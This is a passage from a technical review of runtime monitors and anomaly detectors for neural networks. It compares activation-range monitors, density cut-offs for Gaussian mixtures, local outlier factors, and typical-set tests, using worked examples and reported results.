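They also changed the monitor's target to images that the classifier got wrong, whether or not the images came from an unfamiliar source. They ran the tests with *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024), a tool for tuning and comparing monitors. They set each monitor's cut-off so that 90% of correctly classified images would raise no alarm. The table gives the percentage of errors caught in six of the eleven tests on a CIFAR-10 classifier.

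| Misclassified images | 2021 monitor | One range per neuron | Ranges for three clusters | One joint Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 images | 10.8 | 5.2 | 21.7 | 24.2 |
| Traffic signs | 19.0 | 19.0 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 7.8 | 3.4 | 19.5 | 18.9 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 5.6 | 1.6 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Changed contrast | 20.0 | 12.0 | 32.4 | 42.5 |
| Changed lighting | 15.8 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 34.5 |

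The last three columns use the last hidden layer and its pre-activations, the weighted sums to which each unit applies its fixed function. The 2021 monitor uses activations from the layer before that. The joint Gaussian models all the neurons together, including their correlations.

A monitor that raised alarms at random on 10% of images would catch 10% of the errors. The monitor with one range per neuron caught less than that in nine of the eleven tests. Because the cut-off is a whole number of neurons, the true false-alarm rate may have been somewhat below 10%, but this is unlikely to explain a catch rate of 1.6%. The misclassified images apparently stayed within the normal ranges more often than the correctly classified ones did.

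Clustering raised the catch rate by at least 11 points in all eleven tests, compared with using one range per neuron. Many of the errors may have produced activations that fell between groups of normal ones, where a single wide range would still accept them, but Hashemi and colleagues did not test this.

Without clustering, the joint Gaussian beat the clustered ranges in six of the eleven tests, so accounting for correlations may help about as much as clustering. Adding clusters to the joint Gaussian lowered its catch rate in every test, probably because each cluster had fewer images for estimating its covariance.

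### Monitors from 2026

Newer box monitors count how many neurons have values outside their ranges instead of rejecting an input for a single one. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest and largest training values in each cluster as limits, with far more clusters than earlier monitors. A CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images gets about 70 clusters of about 70 images each. Although each range contains all of its cluster's training values, a new image from the same distribution still has roughly a 3% chance of falling outside the range of any given neuron.

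On images plainly different from CIFAR-10, this method's AUROC was 0.945, compared with 0.897 for a Mahalanobis detector and 0.930 for a nearest-neighbour detector. On ImageNet the three scores were 0.918, 0.743 and 0.902. Some of the advantage comes from monitoring extra layers, since with only the last hidden layer the CIFAR-10 score was 0.925, slightly below the nearest-neighbour detector's. Measuring how far values fell outside their allowed ranges, rather than counting how many did, made little difference. It raised the CIFAR-10 score to 0.952 but lowered the score on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, from 0.880 to 0.873.

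RangeAD sets one range per neuron for all classes together, without clustering. On twelve datasets of tabular records, Hinkamp et al. report an average AUROC of at least 0.79, against 0.76 for the best of the other methods. RangeAD beat almost all of those methods even when the monitored network had random, untrained weights, so much of its performance on these datasets can't depend on what the network has learned.

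*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a box monitor on a network that finds the runway in camera images during aircraft landing. The network got 20% of the test images wrong. The monitor caught about a fifth of these errors, but it also raised false alarms on 6.6% of all test images. Adding two monitors that check the flight conditions and the image itself raised the share of errors caught to about half and the false alarms to 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider this insufficient for safety-critical use.

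Their image monitor checks brightness, saturation and two other properties against limits such as the most extreme 1% of the fitted training distribution. If the limits cut off 1% at both ends, at most 8% of images like the training ones should fail, but 19% of the test images failed because the test set shows different runways, some from positions outside the intended conditions. Under the heaviest random noise, however, the image monitor rejected every image, while the box monitor caught only 6% of the network's errors.

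Single neurons may also be the wrong thing to monitor. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that a single neuron in a large transformer network rarely represents a single feature, such as a runway edge. A range for one neuron therefore limits a blend of features. They instead learned 512 directions in activation space that correspond better to separate features. A monitor using 34 of these directions reached an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial test set, but it was a trained classifier, so its score is not directly comparable with those of monitors fitted only to normal data.

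### Four ways to set the limits

The most common rule is the mean plus or minus k standard deviations. It needs only two numbers per neuron, but a few bad values in the supposedly normal data can distort both. Take nine activations:

0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2

The values have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.42, so the range for k = 3 runs from 0.2 to 2.8. If a faulty input changes the last value from 2.2 to 22, the mean rises to 3.7 and the standard deviation to 6.9. The range then runs from −16.9 to 24.3, which includes the faulty value.

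Medians resist this. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the values from their own median. Here the median is 1.5 and the MAD is 0.2, both before and after the change, because moving the largest value farther out does not change which value is in the middle. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation for Gaussian data. The median plus or minus three scaled MADs gives a range of 0.6 to 2.4 in both cases. As long as fewer than half of the values are bad, the median stays within the range of the good ones.

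The MAD can also fail on neural networks, because many units output exactly 0 whenever their weighted sum is negative. If a unit outputs 0 for more than half of the normal inputs, both its median and its MAD are 0, so the allowed range shrinks to a single point and every positive activation counts as an outlier. Using the weighted sums themselves (the pre-activations) usually avoids this.

An equal-tail range cuts off the same share of normal data at each end. RangeAD works this way, usually with 1% or 0.1% per side. When the preparation data may contain anomalies, Hinkamp et al. recommend cutting off some of each tail rather than using the smallest and largest values as limits. Cutting the tails protects the range only if the bad values on each side make up a smaller share of the data than the share cut off. Suppose 95% of the data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1,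 and the other 5% are bad values at 20. Cutting off 0.5% per side leaves the upper limit at 20, while allowing three scaled MADs on either side of the median gives a range of −3.1 to 3.3.

Hinkamp et al. found that limits at or beyond the smallest and largest values gave the fewest false alarms but an AUROC of at most 0.76, while equal-tail ranges reached almost 0.8. Limits based on the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the data, had about the same AUROC as equal-tail ranges but gave many more false alarms.

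The fourth option is the region of highest density, which can consist of several separate ranges. It applies the density rule to one neuron, allowing every value whose density is above the cut-off. Like the equal-tail rule, it is vulnerable to bad data. In the example, the 5% of values at 20 would form their own dense cluster, which the region would include.

The four rules also differ in how they handle skewed activations. Gao, He and colleagues (2025), in *TSRE*, found that activations in image classifiers are often skewed, so a range centred on the mean is in the wrong place. They use ranges to clip extreme values before computing a separate anomaly score, and they shift both limits to correct for the skew.

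Suppose a neuron's activations follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which is densest at 0 and falls off above it. The range within two standard deviations of the mean is −1 to 3, but no activation can be below 0. An equal-tail range that leaves out 2.5% at each end runs from 0.03 to 3.7, so it excludes the values closest to 0, where normal activations are most concentrated. The 95% region of highest density runs from 0 to 3.0.

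### A gap between two peaks

The advantage of density is clearest when normal values form two groups. Suppose half of a neuron's normal activations follow a Gaussian with mean −3 and standard deviation 1, and the other half follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. The density is about 0.2 at the two peaks, near −3 and 3, but only 0.0044 at 0, about 45 times lower.

The mean and the median are both 0, where the density between the peaks is lowest. The variance is 1 + 3² = 10, so the standard deviation is 3.16. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is 3, or 4.45 after scaling.

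| Rule | Values accepted | Normal values rejected | Accepts 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ± 3 standard deviations | −9.5 to 9.5 | Almost none | Yes |
| Median ± 3 scaled MADs | −13.3 to 13.3 | Almost none | Yes |
| Equal tails, 1% in total | −5.3 to 5.3 | 1% | Yes |
| 99% region of highest density | −5.55 to −0.42 and 0.42 to 5.55 | 1% | No |

The scaled MAD gives the widest range. Bad data has little effect on it, but its scaling assumes a single Gaussian, and here most values are far from the centre. The 2021 monitor's rule of two standard deviations relies on the same assumption, so it would reject about 0.04% of these normal values instead of the expected 5%.

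A smaller k does not help, because 0 is at the centre of the range and would be the last value rejected. With k = 0.5, the range from −1.6 to 1.6 rejects 92% of normal values and still accepts 0. Equal tails have the right false-alarm rate, but they also accept everything between their limits. The density rule does better here because it can exclude the gap. If we allow it to reject 5% of normal values instead of 1%, it rejects everything within about 1.04 of 0.

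How much this matters depends on where anomalies fall. If they were spread evenly between −10 and 10, the highest-density region would accept 51% of them and the equal-tail range 53%. If they cluster around 0, for instance because unfamiliar inputs activate the neuron only weakly, the highest-density region rejects most of them and the equal-tail range rejects none.

The density estimate also has to be accurate enough to show the gap. A single Gaussian fitted to these values has its peak at 0 and gives a density of 0.126 there, about 28 times the true value. Applying a density cut-off to it would produce another range centred on 0. A two-component mixture would fix this.

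*Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) reports substantially better detection of out-of-distribution inputs using a score that measures how well normal data cover each neuron's states. But even a perfect density for each neuron would accept the combination (1, 5) from the earlier example, because each value is common on its own. Rejecting it requires a joint density or separate clusters.

The two peaks in this example are equally high, so a single density cut-off treats both groups alike. When one peak is much lower, the same cut-off may reject ordinary values near that peak.

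## One density cut-off for peaks of unequal height

Pang and Li argue that real data usually have peaks of different heights, and suggest that this explains the disappointing results of many density-based detectors.

In a distribution with one peak, such as a single Gaussian, the density falls steadily away from the peak, so a lower density means a less typical point. When a distribution has several peaks of different heights, the densities around each peak cover a different range. A normal point near a low peak can then have the same density as an anomaly near a high peak, or even a lower density. This problem remains even when the mixture matches the normal data exactly.

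Using one density cut-off for the whole mixture is still common practice. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) fits a mixture to 1,000 spectra and flags the 1% with the lowest density, regardless of which component they are nearest to.

### Points A and B

To illustrate the argument, Pang and Li generated two-dimensional normal data with a dense region and a sparse region, and fitted a Gaussian mixture to them. They marked two test points. Point A looks normal because it lies very close to known normal samples, while point B looks anomalous. Both have a density of e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025, so any density cut-off accepts both or rejects both.

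Pang and Li tried two cut-offs. At e⁻⁷ (about 0.0009), the boundary fits the sparse region well but is so loose around the dense one that it accepts many anomalies. At e⁻⁴·³ (about 0.014), the boundary fits the dense region well but rejects all the normal data in the sparse one. Raising the cut-off from the first value towards the second reduces the number of anomalies accepted but increases the amount of normal data rejected.

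They judged by eye which points were anomalous and reported no error rates. The demonstration therefore shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does or how much it worsens detection.

### A common narrow group and a rare broad one

A one-dimensional example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 90% of a unit's normal activations follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the other 10% follow one with mean 10 and standard deviation 3:

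p(x) = 0.9 N(x; 0, 0.1²) + 0.1 N(x; 10, 3²)

The density is 3.59 at the narrow group's peak and 0.0133 at the broad group's, a ratio of 270. The weights contribute a factor of 9 to this ratio and the standard deviations a factor of 30.

An activation at the centre of the broad group, x = 10, is as typical of that group as it can be, and the density there is 0.0133. Near the narrow group, the density falls to the same value at x = 0.335, which is 3.35 standard deviations from the narrow peak. Only about 0.08% of the narrow group's activations are that far out. A density cut-off can't reject the point at 0.335 without also rejecting essentially the whole broad group.

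The table gives the consequences of three choices of tail mass.

| Share of all normal data rejected | Density cut-off | Narrow group rejected | Broad group rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0034 | 0.02% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.0105 | 0.06% | 49% |
| 10% | 0.0133 | 0.08% | 99% |

The cut-off that keeps 95% of all the data rejects about half of the broad group. That group makes up a tenth of the normal data but accounts for 99% of the false alarms. The overall false-alarm rate is the intended 5%, so an operator who checks only that figure would not notice this imbalance.

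The broad group's rarity and spread both raise its rejection rate. If the two groups were equally common, the 5% cut-off would reject 10% of the broad group and 0.2% of the narrow one. If instead both had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the weights stayed at 90% and 10%, it would reject 32% of the rare group and 2% of the common one. In a layer with thousands of units, spread usually matters far more than rarity.

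### Rare but legitimate inputs

A detector like this one flags even typical members of an unusual group. For a language model, such a group might be questions in a language with few speakers. If the activations for those questions were also widely scattered, the people asking them would trigger most of the alarms.

*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes a neural network trained to recognize healthy tissue and several kinds of abnormal tissue in images. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance is meant to flag anything else. A single cut-off that accepted 99% of all scores rejected almost no healthy samples, but it rejected a significant share of samples from the known abnormal kinds.

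Rare classes also cause trouble for detectors that do not use density. According to *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation* (2024), classifiers tend to be less confident about classes with few training examples, so detectors often mistake inputs from those classes for out-of-distribution ones. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that unbalanced training data often lead to many false alarms. Switching from density to confidence is therefore unlikely to prevent false alarms on rare inputs.

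### A separate cut-off for each component

The most direct remedy is to give each component its own cut-off. This means assigning each held-out normal point to the component most likely to have produced it, then setting each component's cut-off so that 5% of its assigned points have a lower density under that component alone. A new input passes if its density under its most likely component meets that component's cut-off.

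In the example, this accepts activations from −0.20 to 0.20 and from 4.1 to 15.9, and rejects 5% of each group. It rejects the point at 0.335 but accepts the one at 10, which no single density cut-off can do.

The histopathology detector uses the same remedy, with a cut-off for each predicted class. *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) learns a threshold for each class because some classes are much more varied than others. I-defender, the detector of adversarial images, had separate cut-offs for its classes in 2018. But mixture components, unlike classes, don't come with labels. EM may split one natural group into several components or cover two groups with one, so equal false-alarm rates for components don't guarantee equal rates for the groups that people care about.

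Separate cut-offs also accept bad training data as normal. Suppose a faulty sensor produced 1% of the supposedly normal data, scattered around 50 with a standard deviation of 3. The density there is at most 0.0013, so the single 5% cut-off would reject all such values. If the faulty values get their own component, its cut-off accepts 95% of them. Neither rule distinguishes a rare legitimate group from a rare faulty one, so somebody has to inspect the data in the small components.

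### The smallest Mahalanobis distance

Another option is to compute an input's Mahalanobis distance to each component and use the smallest as the anomaly score. This score leaves out the weights and the determinants of the covariances, which make the peaks unequal. The centres at 0 and 10 both score 0. A cut-off of 1.96 accepts the same two ranges as the separate cut-offs and again rejects 5% of each group.

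The two methods agree here because both groups are Gaussian. The squared distance follows the same chi-squared distribution in every d-dimensional Gaussian component, so one cut-off rejects the same share of each. If one group has heavier tails than a Gaussian, the shared cut-off rejects too many of its members. Setting that group's cut-off separately, using held-out data, corrects for this.

Broad components cause a different problem because they can extend into the region around narrow ones. The point at 0.335 is 3.35 standard deviations from the narrow group's mean but only 3.22 from the broad group's, so its score is 3.22. At a looser cut-off of 3.5, the broad component accepts everything from −0.5 to 20.5, including the whole narrow group. An activation five of the narrow group's standard deviations from its mean would therefore pass.

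*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) describes the Mahalanobis distance and the distance to the nearest training points as stand-ins for density. The Mahalanobis distance works as a stand-in for a single Gaussian, but not when it is the smallest distance to several components with different spreads. The nearest-neighbour distance tracks density more closely and has the same weakness, because members of a broad, rare group lie farther from each other.

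### Density relative to the neighbours

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, so it needs neither a mixture nor a list of groups. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) introduced it with an argument much like Pang and Li's. The paper's example has a sparse cluster of 400 points, a dense cluster of 100 and two outliers. One outlier lies just outside the dense cluster and is closer to it than the points of the sparse cluster are to each other. A rule that flags points with too few others within a fixed distance therefore can't flag this outlier without also flagging many normal points.

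The calculation has one setting, the number of neighbours k.

1. For every training point, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. This is the point's k-distance.
2. For the point being scored, find its k nearest training points. The reachability distance to each of them is the actual distance or that neighbour's k-distance, whichever is larger. Taking the larger one reduces chance variation between points that are very close together.
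3. Average the k reachability distances and take the inverse. This is the point's local density.
4. Compute the local density of each neighbour in the same way, divide it by the point's own, and average the k ratios. The result is the LOF.

A LOF near 1 means that a point is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a much larger value means that it is more isolated than they are. Breunig and colleagues proved that if the largest reachability distance in a cluster is 1 + ε times the smallest, every point deep inside the cluster has a LOF between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε. This holds for a cluster of any density, because making the whole cluster sparser increases all the distances by the same factor.

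With 1,000 training points spaced as the example's mixture predicts and k = 20, the local outlier factor (LOF) is about 1 at x = 10 and about 3 at x = 0.335, so the two points get different scores despite having equal density. Breunig and colleagues found the same pattern in a test with one sparse Gaussian cluster, one dense Gaussian cluster and two uniform clusters. With k = 40, most points in all four clusters had a LOF of about 1, and seven outliers had much higher values.

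k determines how large a group must be to count as normal. Another of Breunig and colleagues' datasets had groups of 10, 35 and 500 points. The group of 10 stood out strongly for k between 10 and 35, and the group of 35 began to stand out at k = 45. A rare legitimate group with fewer than k training examples can therefore still trigger false alarms. They advise computing the LOF for a range of k values, all at least 10, and taking the highest LOF. This makes it harder to miss an outlier but increases the risk of false alarms for small groups.

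A small k has its own drawback if the training data contain anomalies. *Hierarchical Reference Sets for Robust Unsupervised Detection of Scattered and Clustered Outliers* (2026) points out that outliers in a tight cluster can go undetected, because each has close neighbours that are just as crowded. This matters less when the training data are clean, since new anomalies are then compared only with normal points.

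Breunig and colleagues also tried LOF on 64-dimensional colour histograms of television pictures and found reasonable outliers, with LOF values of up to 7. Others have since applied LOF to language-model activations, which have thousands of dimensions.

### Relearning the weights

Pang and Li's own remedy, DiGMM (discrimination-integrated GMM), keeps a single cut-off but changes the weights of the components. It first fits an ordinary mixture with EM and keeps the means and covariances. For each training point xᵢ, it lists the densities under the separate components in a vector **p**(xᵢ). It then chooses new weights **w** and a cut-off ρ to minimise

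½‖**w**‖² + (1/(νn)) Σ max(ρ − **w**·**p**(xᵢ), 0) − ρ

An input counts as normal if **w**·**p**(x) is greater than the cut-off ρ. The first term of the training objective keeps the weights small. The second penalizes each training point below the cut-off in proportion to how far below it is. The last term rewards a high cut-off, which pulls the boundary in toward the normal data.

The setting ν limits the share of training points rejected. Raising ρ by a small amount δ lowers the last term by δ and raises the second by δ/(νn) for each rejected point. These changes cancel when νn points are rejected, so with ν = 0.05 the method rejects about 5% of the training data. The new weights need not sum to 1, so **w**·**p**(x) is no longer a probability density.

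This objective has the same form as that of a one-class support vector machine, a standard anomaly detector that learns a boundary without estimating a density. The detector maps each point to a list of features, then fits a flat boundary with most of the normal data on one side and the origin, where all features are zero, on the other. In DiGMM the features are the component densities. Pang and Li reason that a normal point has a high density under at least one component and so lies far from the origin, while an anomaly has a low density under all of them and so lies close to it.

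That reasoning is weaker when components differ in spread. In the example, the broad component's density at its centre is only 0.133. An activation 2.6 standard deviations from the narrow group's mean has the same density under the narrow component, so the most typical member of the broad group has no higher a density than a rather unusual member of the narrow one.

Solving the optimisation for the example, with ν = 0.05 and unlimited data, shows that DiGMM helps only a little. The ratio of the narrow component's weight to the broad one's falls from 9:1 to about 1:2, but it would have to fall to 1:30 for the peaks to be equally high. The new boundary rejects 39% of the broad group, down from 49%, and 1.3% of the narrow group.

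| Rule, with 5% of normal data rejected | Activations accepted | Total length | Narrow group rejected | Broad group rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single density cut-off | −0.34 to 0.34 and 7.95 to 12.05 | 4.8 | 0.06% | 49% |
| DiGMM | −0.25 to 0.25 and 7.4 to 12.6 | 5.7 | 1.3% | 39% |
| Separate cut-offs, or smallest Mahalanobis distance | −0.20 to 0.20 and 4.1 to 15.9 | 12.2 | 5% | 5% |

Pang and Li's only evidence for DiGMM is a plot of their own two-dimensional data, in which its boundary encloses both the dense and the sparse region well. They did not test DiGMM on real data or neural-network activations, report error rates, or compare it with separate cut-offs for the components. It would also need changes to work on a large layer, because it uses densities rather than their logarithms.

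### What the smallest volume guarantees

The single density cut-off has one advantage in the table, as it accepts the shortest total length. Ruff and colleagues describe this smallest-volume property, which holds for any number of peaks. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets* (Scott and Nowak, 2006) illustrates it with a mixture of two Gaussians.

The region where the density is above τ is the smallest region that holds its share of the data. To prove this, suppose we turn it into another region with the same share by removing some parts and adding others with the same total probability, say 2%. The removed parts have a density above τ, so their volume is less than 0.02/τ. The added parts have a density of at most τ, so their volume is at least 0.02/τ. The new region is therefore larger.

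A small region is best if anomalies are equally likely everywhere. Järve and colleagues derive this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. To catch the most anomalies at any false-alarm rate, a detector should rank inputs by the ratio of their density among anomalies to their density among normal inputs. If the density among anomalies is the same everywhere, only the density among normal inputs affects the ranking, so ranking by low density gives the highest possible AUROC.

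This is a serious reply to Pang and Li, because under that assumption their points A and B are equally likely to be normal, however many peaks there are. Unequal peaks therefore do not by themselves make density a bad guide to normality. In the one-dimensional example, suppose that 1% of inputs are anomalies, spread evenly between −10 and 30. An input at x = 10 or x = 0.335 then has about a 1.9% chance of being an anomaly. The single density cut-off accepts 12% of these anomalies, while the separate cut-offs accept 30%.

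The conclusion changes if anomalies tend to resemble common inputs. Suppose they instead follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, perhaps because most of them are slightly altered versions of inputs from the narrow group. An input at 0.335 now has about a 33% chance of being an anomaly and one at 10 has almost no chance, even though the two points still have the same density among normal inputs. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang (2022) rejects the belief that density should be lower on out-of-distribution data and argues for using a ratio of two densities instead.

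The choice of how to measure volume is an assumption about anomalies. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, point out that density is always measured relative to some reference distribution, and that Gaussian mixtures implicitly use a uniform one. A uniform reference may be reasonable when nothing else is known, but a different reference changes the densities, and therefore which points count as anomalies at the same cut-off. One-class support vector machines usually make the same uniform assumption, according to *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020), so a detector that adopts their form usually keeps that assumption.

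Knowledge about likely anomalies can be built into the reference distribution. Steinwart and colleagues, and later Scott and Nowak, suggest drawing artificial anomalies from this distribution and training a classifier to separate them from normal data. With uniform noise, this would take an enormous number of samples in high dimensions. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* reports that this difficulty does not seem to arise for images when the anomalous examples are natural photographs.

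An operator may want every group of legitimate users to face the same false-alarm rate, rather than the smallest total volume. This requires the smallest region that keeps 95% of each group, and the separate cut-offs in the example come very close to it. They accept two and a half times the length that the single cut-off does, because keeping 95% of a widely scattered group takes more space. Any anomalies in that extra space will pass.

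## House numbers rated more probable than the training photographs

A density detector can also fail because anomalies have a higher density than nearly all the normal data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported this for several leading image models of the time in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to their training photographs.

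These models were neural networks that estimated densities over pixel values, not Gaussian mixtures fitted to activations. But one explanation, based on the geometry of high-dimensional distributions, also applies to a Gaussian fitted to a layer's activations.

### Densities from a normalising flow

The main model was Glow, a normalising flow. A flow is a trained invertible map that turns an image x into a vector z of the same length, so that normal images end up looking like samples from a standard Gaussian. The density of any image then follows from two terms:

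log p(x) = log N(z; 0, I) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

The first term is the Gaussian log-density at z. The second measures how much the map expands the space around x, and a larger expansion means a higher density.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed densities for new CIFAR-10 images and for SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. Each image in both sets has 3,072 values. The team repeated the test with Fashion-MNIST's clothing and MNIST's handwritten digits. The table gives the average bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so fewer bits mean a higher density.

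| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, training images | 2.902 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, new images | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between SVHN and new CIFAR-10 images adds up to about 2,289 nats of log-density over all 3,072 dimensions. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.083 for this pair in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019).

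Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The whole distribution of SVHN densities was shifted upward, so a few odd images were not responsible. The reversal was present throughout training, and averaging five separately trained models hardly changed it. It also appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and in a variational autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them. In Glow, SVHN's higher density came from the expansion term, but a version of Glow with the same expansion everywhere still showed the reversal. A Glow trained on SVHN did give CIFAR-10 a lower density than SVHN.

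SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's variance is between 11% and 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. An approximate calculation for the constant-expansion Glow predicted that lower variance alone would raise the density, whatever the model's parameters. In a test of this prediction, moving pixels toward middle grey raised the density of both datasets. Images of a single constant colour had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

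### The empty centre of a Gaussian

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation based on the typical set, the region that contains nearly all samples from a distribution. In high dimensions, this region can exclude the point of highest density.

In a standard Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions, the log-density at distance r from the centre is −3,764 − r²/2. For a random sample, r² is the sum of 4,096 squared standard normal values, so it averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90.5. Samples therefore lie close to radius 64, with 99% of them between 62.2 and 65.8. Their log-densities average −5,812 with a standard deviation of 45.

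The centre's log-density is 2,048 higher than that average, or about 45 standard deviations. Yet the chance that a sample falls within even half the typical radius is below e^−1300, because there is almost no volume near the centre. The volume of a thin shell at radius r grows as r⁴⁰⁹⁵, which outweighs the falling density until r reaches about 64.

A log-density cut-off set to flag 1% of the distribution would be −5,919. It would flag every point more than 65.6 from the centre and accept every point nearer than that, including the centre itself.

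Accepting the centre does no harm if anomalies are spread evenly over the space, because the region inside radius 62.2 makes up less than e^−200 of the accepted volume and anomalies would practically never land in it. It is a mistake only if anomalies concentrate there. Nalisnick and colleagues conjecture that something similar happens with images. As evidence, they note that samples drawn from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers, even though house numbers have a higher density than the training photographs.

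### A cut-off on both sides

If normal samples have neither very low nor very high densities, a detector can reject both. The average of −log p(x) over a distribution's own samples is its entropy, H. A point belongs to the typical set if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

For a d-dimensional Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ in every direction, −log p(x) is (d/2) log 2πσ² + ‖x − μ‖²/(2σ²), and H is (d/2) log 2πσ² + d/2. Subtracting one from the other gives

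½ |‖x − μ‖²/σ² − d| ≤ ε

This accepts points in a shell of radius about σ√d around the mean. In the 4,096-dimensional example, setting ε to 117 rejects 1% of samples, about half because they are too far from the mean and half because they are too close to it.

Neural networks have no such formula for H, so Nalisnick and colleagues estimate it from data. Their test scores a batch of M inputs at a time.

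1. Average −log p(x) over the training data to estimate H.
2. Draw many random batches of M inputs, with replacement, from held-out normal data. For each batch, average −log p(x) and record how far the average is from H in either direction.
3. Set the cut-off so that 99% of these batches fall within it.
4. Flag a new batch if its average is farther from H than the cut-off.

The table gives the share of anomalous batches that the test flagged with Glow. The false-alarm rate was at most 2%.

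| Glow trained on | Anomalies | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Larger batches help because averaging ten inputs shrinks random variation by a factor of about three, which makes a small systematic shift easier to detect. But all ten must come from the same source, and Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) argue in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that this is unrealistic for most applications. Someone screening requests one at a time has to judge each one separately.

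Some anomalies go undetected even in large batches. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 CIFAR-100 images. When the training set was CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs, CIFAR images had almost exactly the same distribution of densities as the normal data, so no cut-off on density, one-sided or two-sided, can separate them.

In the Gaussian example, the test misses the vector whose 4,096 entries all equal 1. This vector lies at radius 64, so its density is exactly typical, yet no random sample would look like it. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, under mild conditions, every score has this problem. Even with perfect knowledge of the distribution of normal data, there is a different distribution that produces exactly the same scores,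 and the detector does no better than guessing against it.

### Errors in regions with almost no probability

Zhang and colleagues reject the typical-set account. They argue that the source of CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, even with unlimited samples, so house numbers have zero density under the true distribution. On this view, the models are wrong to assign them high density. Le Lan and Dinh's proof that density can fail to identify anomalies even under a perfect model would not apply either, because changing coordinates cannot make a zero density positive.

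An earlier paper, *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019), gives a one-dimensional example of such an error, in which a badly fitting Gaussian peaks at a value that is very unusual in the data. Zhang and colleagues show that even a model good enough to generate realistic photographs can be this wrong.

Suppose the normal data consist of a million equally likely images, and an unfamiliar source has 10,000 images. A model gives slightly more than 1% of its probability to the unfamiliar images, divided equally among them, and divides the rest equally among the normal images. Each unfamiliar image then has a probability just above one in a million, and each normal image just below. Yet about 99% of the images the model generates are still normal, and its average log-probability on normal images has fallen only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. If the unfamiliar source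 had only 100 images, moving about 0.01% of the probability would be enough to make each of them more probable than a normal image.

If this account is right, the reversal should disappear once a model learns to assign almost no density outside the normal data. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows can do this for a particular pair of datasets if the training explicitly lowers the density of the second one. Zhang and colleagues did the same with a version of PixelCNN and kept high densities on the normal images. So the models are flexible enough, but the training needs examples of the anomalies. Normal data alone can't ensure low density elsewhere. Kirichenko and colleagues proved that a distribution can keep its density at every training image and still have an arbitrarily high density at any finite set of other images.

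Zhang and colleagues also think the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences with all heads gives a set that is just as small and slightly more probable. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore don't justify calling all heads an anomaly unless one also expects anomalies that look like it.

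They also argue, less convincingly, that overlap between normal and anomalous images would have an implausible consequence, since a wrong model might then detect anomalies better than the true distribution. To demonstrate this, they treated one trained Glow as the truth and fitted a second Glow to its samples. Against celebrity faces, the second model's AUROC was 0.98 and the true density's was 0.96. This should be expected if the best score is a ratio of two densities, because an error in the normal density can happen to bring it closer to that ratio.

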